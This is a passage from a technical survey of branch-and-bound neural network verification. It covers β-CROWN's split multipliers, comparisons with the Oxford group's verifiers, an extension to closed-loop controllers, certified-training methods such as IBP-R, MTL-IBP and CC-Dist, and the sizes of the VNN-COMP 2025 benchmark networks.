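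Salman and colleagues had shown that the slopes correspond to dual variables of the linear program. With the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes therefore give the same output bound as solving the linear program exactly. But the intermediate bounds also come from propagation, so they depend on slopes in earlier layers, and a gradient step can tighten them along with the output bound. A linear-programming solver has to treat $l$ and $u$ as constants, because the problem stops being linear if they vary. In an example plotted in *Fast and Complete*, the optimised bound soon becomes tighter than the one from the original linear program. A new linear program built from the improved intermediate bounds gives a bound only slightly tighter than the optimised one.

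The verifier bounds 400 subproblems at once on the Base network and 200 on Wide and Deep. The Oxford group was already batching subproblems in much the same way, and *Fast and Complete* describes Lagrangian Decomposition as concurrent work. The paper objects that the Oxford solver handles a more complicated problem and typically needs hundreds of iterations per subproblem.

The measured difference between the two methods was smaller than that objection suggests. On the full OVAL data, with one CPU and one GPU for each method, *Fast and Complete* averaged 634 seconds on the hard Base properties, and Lagrangian Decomposition averaged 628. *Fast and Complete* took 27% less time on Wide (375 seconds against 511) and was nearly three times as fast on Deep (82 against 230). Both used BaBSR's branching rule, so the difference comes mainly from the bounds.

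### A multiplier for each split

After a split, propagation replaces the chosen ReLU with the identity or with zero, but unlike linear programming, it still minimises over the whole input box in its last step, including inputs that the split has excluded.

Suppose a verifier kept CROWN's slopes in the example above and had to split both ReLUs. The network is then linear in each of the four subproblems:

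| State of $a$ | State of $b$ | Output | Bound over the whole box | Bound that respects the splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $s$ | $-4$ | 0 |
| active | inactive | $2s$ | $-8$ | 0 |
| inactive | active | $-s$ | $-4$ | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No ReLU is left to split, but three of the bounds are still below $-1$, so the search has failed to prove a true property and more time will not help. *Fast and Complete* proves that branch-and-bound with such bounds is incomplete. Its verifier therefore uses linear programs when the search gets stuck, for example when the list of subproblems reaches 12,000. If a linear program settles a subproblem, the verifier also tries one on the parent, and may be able to discard everything below that parent.

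Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for this fallback. They attach a Lagrange multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ to each split. Take a first-layer ReLU with input $\hat{x}_j = w^T x + b_j$, and suppose the verifier has fixed it as active. Let $a^T x + c$ be the linear lower bound that propagation gives for the output $f$. Then

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{C},\; \hat{x}_j \ge 0} f(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \min_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \; \bigl[\, a^T x + c - \beta\,(w^T x + b_j) \,\bigr].$$

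The subtracted term is never negative where the split holds, so the bound is valid for any $\beta \ge 0$. Where the split fails, the term raises the objective, so the minimum is less likely to fall on those inputs. For an inactive ReLU, the term's sign is reversed. For a ReLU deeper in the network, the verifier adds $-\beta$ to its backward coefficient and continues to the earlier layers, so the calculation still takes only one backward pass.

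If $\mathcal{C}$ is a box with centre $x_0$ and half-width $\epsilon$, the inner minimum has a formula:

$$(a - \beta w)^T x_0 - \epsilon\,\lVert a - \beta w \rVert_1 + c - \beta b_j.$$

In the second row of the table, $a = (2, 2)$, $w = (1, 1)$, $x_0 = 0$ and $\epsilon = 2$, and the constants are zero. The formula gives $-4\,|2 - \beta|$, which rises from $-8$ at $\beta = 0$ to 0 at $\beta = 2$.

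Wang and colleagues prove that, if the intermediate bounds are fixed, this method reaches the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints when it uses the best slopes and multipliers. As with the Oxford dual, contradictory splits let the bound rise without limit, so the verifier doesn't need a linear-programming solver to be complete.

They also optimise the intermediate bounds. In principle each hidden unit needs its own slopes and multipliers, so the number of variables grows with the square of the network's width. To limit this growth, units in the same layer share slopes and multipliers. This larger problem is no longer concave, so the solver may miss the best values, but every value it tries gives a valid bound.

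### The same optimum by another route

Lagrangian Decomposition already enforced the split constraints that bound propagation needed β multipliers to enforce. It gives each ReLU its own copy of its input, and a split cuts that copy's range at zero. In the second row of the table, the Oxford dual gives a bound of 0 even with all its multipliers set to zero.

For given splits and intermediate bounds, the tightest bound that either Lagrangian Decomposition or β-CROWN can reach is the Planet relaxation's optimum, but the two methods optimize different variables. Lagrangian Decomposition optimizes a multiplier for every ReLU's input. β-CROWN optimizes a slope for each unstable ReLU and a multiplier for each split one, and its backward pass determines the remaining dual variables. Both methods can start from CROWN's bound and improve on it.

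Wang and colleagues obtain β-CROWN's bound first from propagation and then from the ordinary dual of the linear program, and nothing here suggests that it derives from the Oxford dual. They cite Lagrangian Decomposition as an earlier GPU method that "only has the same power as LP". For branching, however, they used the Oxford group's BaBSR and FSB as published.

Influence soon ran the other way as well, when OVAL added β-CROWN to its public verifier.

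### β-CROWN against BaDNB

Wang and colleagues tested their verifier on the 100 OVAL properties per network that the Oxford group had used for BaDNB, with the same one-hour limit. Each cell gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounds | Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear program | BaBSR | 2,368 s; 36% | 2,871 s; 49% | 2,751 s; 39% |
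| Lagrangian Decomposition | BaBSR | 808 s; 20% | 506 s; 10% | 266 s; 4% |
| optimised slopes (*Fast and Complete*) | BaBSR | 695 s; 17% | 496 s; 9% | 106 s; 1% |
| Active Set | BaBSR | 382 s; 7% | 166 s; 3% | 190 s; 2% |
| Lagrangian Decomposition (BaDNB) | FSB | 309 s; 7% | 166 s; 4% | 10.5 s; 0% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s; 6% | 118 s; 3% | 6.1 s; 0% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s; 3% | 78 s; 2% | 5.7 s; 0% |

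With FSB, β-CROWN was 2.6 times as fast as BaDNB on Base, 2.1 times on Wide and 1.8 times on Deep. The other verifiers' developers timed them on their own machines, so hardware differences could explain part of that advantage.

The difference is also proportionally larger on the properties that each verifier solved. On Base, three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average, and seven account for 252 seconds of BaDNB's 309-second average. Without the timeouts, the averages work out at about 11 seconds for β-CROWN and 62 seconds for BaDNB.

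Timeouts also make the subproblem counts misleading. β-CROWN with FSB takes about 0.6 milliseconds per subproblem, so each search that runs for the full hour adds millions to its total. Its higher average on Base, 208,018 subproblems against BaDNB's 38,239, therefore doesn't show that its bounds are looser. The comparison is fairer on Deep, where neither verifier timed out and β-CROWN used 41 subproblems to BaDNB's 368. β-CROWN may have needed fewer because its intermediate bounds are tighter, since BaDNB computes its own only once, before the first split.

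The rows that use BaBSR's rule help to isolate the effect of the bounds. Between *Fast and Complete* and β-CROWN, the time fell by a factor of 3 on Base, 4 on Wide and 17 on Deep. Changing the rule from BaBSR to FSB then saved another 48%, 34% and 7%. Oxford's FSB rule still mattered on Base and Wide, the two harder sets, but less than the new bounds did.

### Splitting against tighter relaxations

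A complete verifier that stops early can serve as an incomplete one, because the smallest lower bound among the remaining subproblems is still a valid lower bound for the whole problem. Wang and colleagues used this to compare β-CROWN with methods that rely on one tight relaxation and never split.

One of those methods was SDP-FO, whose authors include Dvijotham and Bunel. It uses semidefinite programming, which generalises linear programming, and its relaxation can capture relations between neurons that Planet's triangles miss. It is also slow, taking two to three hours per property on a GPU. On a digit classifier, SDP-FO proved 43.4% of test images robust and β-CROWN proved 70.5%. An attack had shown that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. On six CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN's lead ranged from 1.9 to 13.7 percentage points. β-CROWN took under a minute per image on average on all seven networks.

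A looser relaxation with many splits beat one that needed much more computation and used no splits. This is good evidence for branch-and-bound, but we can infer little from it about how SDP bounds would perform inside a search, because nobody tested that here.

Bunel and Dvijotham also contributed to jax_verify, DeepMind's open-source verification library. It provides interval bounds, CROWN and several optimisation-based methods, including SDP-FO, through a common interface. It is more a toolbox for computing bounds than a rival to α,β-CROWN, and it is linked to the Oxford work mainly through shared contributors and the dual methods.

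### Cuts, conflicts and curved activations

Later verifiers changed one or two components at a time. MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, changes the bounds by adding *PRIMA*'s joint constraints on groups of ReLUs to a GPU search, with a multiplier for each constraint. It also adjusts the branching scores to account for these constraints. Each subproblem takes longer to bound, but there are fewer of them. The Oxford group had made the same trade-off with Active Set, using a different family of constraints.

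GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN to arbitrary cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every solution of the original problem satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation do not. A cut may involve the inputs and outputs of any ReLUs and the binary variables $\delta$ from the big-M encoding. The verifier moves each cut into the objective with a multiplier, as it does with a split. An integer-programming solver finds the cuts on the CPU, while the GPU computes the bounds. The developers reported that GCP-CROWN solved all the original OVAL properties used in the 2020 competition and verified twice as many OVAL21 properties as the best tool of 2021.

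BICCOS, a later addition to α,β-CROWN, takes its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has discarded a subproblem in which ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 2 inactive. No counterexample can have that combination, so every remaining counterexample satisfies

$$\delta_1 + (1 - \delta_2) \le 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta_1 \le \delta_2.$$

Each BICCOS cut is a learned clause written as a linear inequality. BICCOS tries to shorten the clause by dropping splits that the proof did not need, then uses it to tighten bounds elsewhere in the tree. The plain branch-and-bound algorithm had no place for such information, but adding it through the bounds fits the 2018 framework more neatly than one might have expected.

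NeuralSAT arrives at a similar approach from SAT solving. It keeps the DPLL(T) architecture, including clause learning, and uses bound propagation as its theory solver. It differs from the Oxford verifiers in how subproblems share information. In Zhang and colleagues' CPU experiment, it solved somewhat more problems than α,β-CROWN, but the two tools differ in many other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of clause learning.

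GenBaB lets the verifier split functions that are not made of linear pieces, such as a sigmoid or a sine. It divides the unit's input range at a chosen point and computes new linear bounds on each side. It does the same for operations such as multiplication, which appears in the attention layers of transformers. A finite number of splits no longer makes the relaxation exact, and Wang and colleagues had already warned that completeness is hard to guarantee for such functions. But the verifier can at least search for proofs about networks that BaBSR could not handle at all.

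### How far the field is now branch-and-bound

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2021 and in each of the four following years. MN-BaB came second in 2022 and NeuralSAT second in 2024. All three split the problem into cases and use bounds to rule cases out, so the top of the table has belonged to branch-and-bound in the broad sense, whatever vocabulary the developers prefer.

Some creators of other verifiers now use the Oxford description. Davis and colleagues, who include Katz and Barrett, two of the creators of Reluplex, and Huan Zhang of α,β-CROWN, credit Bunel's group with the unified view. They describe both SMT-based solvers and GPU verifiers as instances of branch-and-bound. They also call FSB "the standard branching heuristic in recent work" and report that BaBSR became the default in many verifiers. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat α,β-CROWN and Marabou as two versions of one method.

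Authors often cite a framework in a background section because reviewers expect it, so such a citation is weak evidence of influence. Reusing a rule, as Shmuel and Katz did when they adapted a branching score, is stronger evidence. By that measure, BaBSR and FSB have been more influential than Lagrangian Decomposition or the learned branching rules.

### From networks to control loops

The framework has also spread to systems in which a network controls a machine. At each time step, the controller $u$ reads the state $x_t$ (say, an aircraft's position and speed) and issues a command, and the laws of motion $F$ determine the next state:

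$$x_{t+1} = x_t + h\,\bigl(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon_t\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the step length, the matrix $B$ describes the effect of the commands, and $\epsilon_t$ is a disturbance. The task is to prove that the system reaches a goal from every allowed starting state and avoids unsafe states along the way. Proving a property of $u$ alone is not enough, because small errors in the bounds can build up over dozens of steps.

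*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) puts all the time steps into one large graph and runs branch-and-bound on it. Earlier methods of this type passed a similar graph to an integer-programming solver, which scaled badly and required ReLU controllers. Its verifier, CLIPPER, replaces each nonlinear law of motion with an upper and a lower linear function over a box of states. CLIPPER can optimise the slopes of these functions, as in α-CROWN, and propagate bounds through the controller and the physics together.

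CLIPPER can split a neuron by fixing its state or narrowing its range, as an ordinary verifier does. It can also divide the range of a state variable, such as the speed at step 15, and build tighter linear bounds for the laws of motion in each part. Splitting a state variable at step 0 is ordinary input splitting, but splitting one at a later step has no counterpart in the verification of a single network. CLIPPER compares the two kinds of split by using a gradient to estimate how much each would raise the bound. Akinwande and colleagues describe this rule as a generalisation of BaBSR.

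They tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for such systems and report that it solved 10, while CORA, the best established tool, solved 8. Calling all of these "solved" is generous, because four of the specifications are false, and on those the tools only computed sets of reachable states. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CORA was faster on three of the five that both proved, by a factor of 14 on one navigation problem (7.4 seconds against 105.5).

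The gain over the integer-programming approach is much clearer. On a problem with a wheeled vehicle, the time fell from 3,941 seconds with the best earlier integer-programming solver to 79 seconds. The experiments replaced continuous motion with discrete steps, so a proof covers the simplified system and may not hold for the real one.

Splitting later states also helped. On two test problems, with both versions limited to 96 subproblems, it gave final sets of states 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than input splitting did, but took 25% and 15% longer. Akinwande and colleagues did not compare their version of BaBSR's score with another rule, so it is unknown how much the score helped.

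Kochenderfer and Barrett helped write the Reluplex paper. Nine years later, they cited the Oxford group for the search and the branching score, and the α,β-CROWN team for the bounds.

### Did fast bounds matter more than the unified view?

A sceptic could say that the Oxford framework was mostly a name for what everyone was doing, and that verification became fast because researchers moved bounds that take little compute onto GPUs. Direct comparisons partly support this. With BaBSR's branching rule unchanged, replacing the linear program with β-CROWN cut the average time from 2,368 to 226 seconds on Base and from 2,751 to 6 seconds on Deep, a larger gain than any branching rule has produced.

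In 2018, Neurify already split ReLUs and ranked them by a gradient score, and two of its developers helped write both *Fast and Complete* and β-CROWN. They could probably have built a similar verifier by putting CROWN's bounds inside Neurify's search, without reading Bunel's paper.

But De Palma and colleagues found that a search using fast propagation bounds on a GPU, without optimising them, timed out far more often than one using Gurobi on a CPU. The large gains came from bounds that a solver could keep improving and that took proper account of the splits. The Oxford group published a GPU method with both features in 2020, a year before β-CROWN. On this evidence, the sceptic can reasonably criticise the unified view, but not the group.

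The effect of the unified view is harder to assess because every GPU verifier in the comparison uses it, so there is no version without it to test. I doubt it was necessary, but it made it easy to see that the linear-programming solver was the bottleneck. It also let the α,β-CROWN team replace the bounds while keeping BaBSR, and later adopt FSB with few other changes. That probably saved researchers some time, though less than β-CROWN saved its users.

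## Which networks can branch-and-bound verify, and can training make it easier?

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same seven-layer architecture and ran the same verifier on both, with up to ten minutes per image. The verifier proved robustness on 64.4% of the first 500 test images for one network and 1.2% for the other. Both networks have the same number of ReLUs, so the difference comes from training, which affects how many ReLUs are unstable and how large the margins are.

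### What makes a property hard to prove

A family of artificial networks, modelled on TwinStream, shows how the difficulty grows. Take $k$ inputs, each between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and give each one a pair of identical ReLUs. The output is

$$y = m + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(\max(x_i, 0) - \max(x_i, 0)\bigr).$$

The two terms always cancel, so $y = m$ and the property $y > 0$ holds with margin $m$. Planet's relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately. At $x_i = 0$ it allows the first to output 0 and the second to output $\epsilon/2$, so each pair lowers the bound by $\epsilon/2$. Splitting one ReLU fixes the sign of $x_i$, which also fixes the other ReLU in that pair, but it does not tighten the relaxation of any other pair. The verifier can discard a subproblem only when fewer than $2m/\epsilon$ pairs remain unsplit.

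| Pairs $k$ | $\epsilon$ | Margin $m$ | Bound before splitting | Splits needed on every branch | Subproblems to discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | $-24$ | 49 | 560 trillion |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | $-9$ | 19 | 524,288 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | $-15$ | 31 | 2.1 billion |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1 | $-1.5$ | 31 | 2.1 billion |
| 50 | 0.03 | 1 | $0.25$ | 0 | 1 |

Fewer unstable ReLUs, a larger margin and a smaller perturbation each shorten the search, sometimes by many orders of magnitude.

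In real networks these quantities affect one another. If a first-layer ReLU has weights $w_i$, its input can move by up to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ in either direction. Increasing $\epsilon$ or letting more inputs vary widens that range, which makes more ReLUs unstable. This fits the group's PCAMNIST results, in which extra inputs and small margins both slowed the verifiers.

### Why better heuristics do not remove the worst case

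A better rule for choosing which ReLU to split would not help with these artificial networks, because the pairs are interchangeable. With 50 pairs and $\epsilon = m = 1$, a verifier that needed 0.6 milliseconds per subproblem, as β-CROWN did on the Base network, would run for more than 10,000 years. A relaxation that described each pair jointly would prove the property immediately, but it would fail on other problems.

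This follows from the NP-completeness of verification. If some quick branching rule and relaxation always needed only polynomially many subproblems, they would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Even with a perfect branching rule and unlimited time to choose each split, some true properties would probably still need search trees of more than polynomial size, because a finished tree is a checkable proof. If every true property had a tree of polynomial size, every 3-SAT formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this too.

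Heuristics can make many verification problems easy, but not all. A developer can also choose which network to verify, and can train one for which the branch-and-bound search stays short.

### Adversarial training and interval-bound training

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss

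$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} \exp\bigl(f_i(x) - f_y(x)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

which is small when the correct label's score is well above the others. For robustness, training should reduce the largest loss anywhere in the region around $x$. Finding that worst case is as hard as verification, so practical methods replace it with a bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

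Adversarial training uses the lower bound. It runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and reduces the loss on the altered image. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training uses the upper bound, computing the loss from the worst score differences that interval arithmetic allows.

Adversarial training can make a network robust to attacks without making that robustness provable. De Palma's hard-to-verify network was trained this way, for perturbations of 2/255 (two brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255). It classified 88.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 73.3% withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Most of those images may be robust, but the verifier could prove almost none of them. At 8/255 it proved none. Verification does sometimes succeed on adversarially trained networks. On TinyImageNet, a harder data set with 200 labels, one such network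 had 17.4% of the first 500 images verified at 1/255.

IBP training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists an IBP-trained network with 67.5% standard accuracy and 56.0% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. IBP training would penalise the toy network as if its output could fall to $-8$, although its true minimum is $-4$. To reduce the loss, a network has to keep its intervals narrow, which restricts what it can compute.

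Training with a tighter relaxation usually gives worse results. According to earlier work cited by Melis and colleagues, this is because losses built from tighter relaxations have more discontinuities and are harder to minimise. The loosest bound is therefore the standard choice for training, although verification requires much tighter ones.

### IBP regularisation

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, designed a training method, IBP-R, for networks that a branch-and-bound verifier will check afterwards. Since the verifier can split ReLUs, interval arithmetic doesn't have to prove robustness on its own. Training only has to leave wide margins and a small relaxation error. After a warm-up phase, IBP-R minimises

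$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_+} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_j \,[-l_j]_+\,[u_j]_+ \;+\; \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is an adversarial loss, approximated by an attack. Its region $\mathcal{C}_+$ is at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be verified, which encourages a margin. The second term sums the areas of Planet's triangles over the hidden units, using bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$ from interval arithmetic. A stable ReLU adds nothing to this sum. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

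The main comparison was with COLT, which trains a network layer by layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached 78.2% standard accuracy and 62.0% verified accuracy, nearly the same as COLT's 78.4% and 61.9%, and trained in less than a third of the time. At 8/255, IBP-R's verified accuracy was only 27.9%, against 34.4% for the best IBP method in the comparison, although that method used a network with about eight times as many parameters.

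The paper also introduces a branching rule, UPB, which reuses multipliers from the bound the verifier has just computed. It multiplies them by the height of each ReLU's triangle to estimate how much splitting that ReLU would improve the bound. This takes one backward pass, whereas FSB has to test a shortlist of candidate splits. On two IBP-R networks, UPB cut average verification time by 11% and 2% compared with FSB. Even with this rule and half an hour per image, 5.7% of properties timed out at 2/255 and 12.6% at 8/255.

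### One coefficient between attack and bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, simplified the idea. They call a family of losses expressive if a single coefficient $\alpha$ moves it continuously from the adversarial loss, at $\alpha = 0$, up to the IBP loss, at $\alpha = 1$. Their plainest example, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

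$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

CC-IBP averages the score differences instead and then computes the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. Suppose there are two labels, and the correct one scores 1 higher than the other at the attacked image but could score 4 lower according to the intervals. The adversarial loss is then 0.31 and the IBP loss is 4.02.

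| $\alpha$ | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 1.12 |

In MTL-IBP, a small coefficient $\alpha$ can have a large effect on training because the interval term is much larger than the other term in the loss. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, the interval term makes up about a ninth of the total.

Raising $\alpha$ lowers standard accuracy and generally makes the network easier to verify with crude bounds. An intermediate value works best with a branch-and-bound verifier. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best value was between 0.001 and 0.01 at a perturbation size of 2/255, and about 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues explain that branch-and-bound is less effective against larger perturbations, so the network has to be trained to be easier to verify.

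A loss with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 may lie above or below the true worst case, so a low value during training does not prove the network robust. Verification happens after training, using the OVAL framework with α,β-CROWN's bounds. In experiments on a separate validation set, the $\alpha$ that estimated the worst case most accurately did not give the best results. Overestimates worked best at 2/255 and underestimates at 8/255.

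Each cell in the table below gives standard accuracy and then verified accuracy, in percent. The third column shows the earlier ReLU method with the highest verified accuracy. SABR computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial example, and STAPS combines SABR with a version of COLT. CROWN-IBP mixes CROWN's bounds with interval bounds. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

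| Data set and perturbation | IBP | Best earlier ReLU method | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.1; 56.2 | SABR: 79.9; 63.3 | 80.1; 63.8 | 80.1; 63.2 | 80.6; 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9; 35.0 | SABR: 52.4; 35.1 | 53.7; 35.3 | 53.4; 35.4 | 54.0; 35.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.4; 19.9 | STAPS: 29.0; 22.2 | 38.6; 26.4 | 37.6; 26.1 | 38.7; 26.2 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 16.0; 6.1 | CROWN-IBP: 16.2; 8.7 | 19.6; 11.9 | 20.2; 12.1 | 22.7; 13.3 |

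The gains are small on CIFAR-10 and large on the two harder data sets, but SABR reached similar results on those two when De Palma and colleagues tuned it carefully. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from tuning. SABR also meets their definition of an expressive loss, so this result supports their view that the exact formula matters little.

### Certified training in 2026

CC-Dist, the method in De Palma's 2026 paper, is meant to recover some of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks have. It first trains such a network as a "teacher", then trains a second network, the "student", with the CC-IBP loss and a penalty for differences between the two networks' values just before the last layer. Over six repetitions on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and verified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. The 64.4% network at the start of this section is a CC-Dist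 student, and the 1.2% network is its teacher.

Melis and colleagues also use a teacher, but their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities for the clean image, even when the student sees the attacked one. A separate IBP term keeps the student verifiable. They take most of the results in their comparison from CTBench, a benchmark that retrains older methods under common conditions.

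| Data set and perturbation | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5; 56.0 | 78.8; 64.4 | 81.6; 64.6 | 79.2; 65.1 | 67.7; 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5; 35.3 | 54.3; 35.4 | 55.1; 35.5 | 53.7; 35.8 | 54.8; 40.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8; 19.8 | 36.0; 27.7 | 43.8; 27.9 | 40.1; 28.2 | 25.7; 18.2 |

AD-CERT has the highest verified accuracy of the ReLU methods, but its lead over CC-Dist is at most half a percentage point. De Palma's repeated runs at 8/255 had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus half a point, so a lead that small could be due to chance. CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy throughout.

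SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, can be verified without branch-and-bound. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input, so if the correct label leads by more than $2\epsilon$, changing each input by up to $\epsilon$ cannot change the prediction. At 8/255, its verified accuracy is almost five points higher than that of any ReLU network in the table. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size.

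Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, doubt that these methods can be ranked by a single pair of standard and verified accuracies for each. They gave each method 300 automated tuning trials per benchmark and compared the best trade-offs between the two accuracies. At 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods for some trade-offs, and they conclude that progress there has stalled. On TinyImageNet, better tuning alone raised both of MTL-IBP's accuracies by about two points, which is four times AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP in verified accuracy.

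They also object to the common practice of tuning on the test set, which De Palma and colleagues acknowledge doing in 2023. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method's results got worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

Verification after training still takes a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which trade-offs were best. Most of the extra time had been spent on properties the verifier still could not settle.

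### How large are the networks?

By 2023, according to De Palma and colleagues, verifiers had scaled to networks the size of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. VGG16 is also the largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the range of the 2025 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
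|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | convolutional classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | changes to one pixel, several or all |
| cGAN | image generator and discriminator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | the generated picture shows an obstacle at the requested distance |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | pixel changes of up to 1/255 |
| Collins RUL | convolutional predictor of a part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | robustness, monotonicity, output ranges |
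| ACAS Xu | collision-avoidance controller | 13,000 | 5 | correct advice across a range of situations |
| LSNC-ReLU | drone controller with a stability function | 275 | 6 | stability |

The organisers accepted networks of these sizes, but a tool can enter a benchmark without solving every property of its networks. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. If a property lets only one pixel of a VGG16 image vary, far fewer ReLUs can be unstable than if every pixel varies. The cGAN networks have only five inputs, which a verifier can split directly. For larger networks and inputs, NNV, one of the competing tools, has an alternative method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

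The transformers are closer in design to language models, but they are tiny. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Instead of the usual layer normalisation, they use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as these transformers.

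For language models, the kind of property to be verified is a harder obstacle than the size of the network. A verifier needs a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, both written as formulas. For a photograph, a box around the pixel values is a reasonable first choice of region. Nobody has a comparable formula for "every request for help with a weapon" or "a harmful answer". A verifier could in principle bound a language model's next word over a small box around one prompt's numerical representation, but a paraphrase of the prompt might lie far outside that box. A language model also feeds each word it produces back into itself, so its behaviour over a whole answer is more like a control loop than a single classification. The sentence classifiers in the competition's safeNLP benchmark have 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

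All the verified accuracies in this section concern small changes to the pixels of particular test images. AD-CERT's 65.1% at 2/255 means that, for 6,508 of 10,000 photographs, the network's label stays correct under any change of up to two brightness levels per colour value. The figure does not cover rotated pictures, pictures from a different camera or photographs outside the test set.

The aircraft, drone and maintenance benchmarks include properties about broader behaviour. One Collins property requires the predicted remaining life to stay within given limits whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges. An engineer could write this requirement as inequalities because each input and output is a physical quantity with a known meaning.
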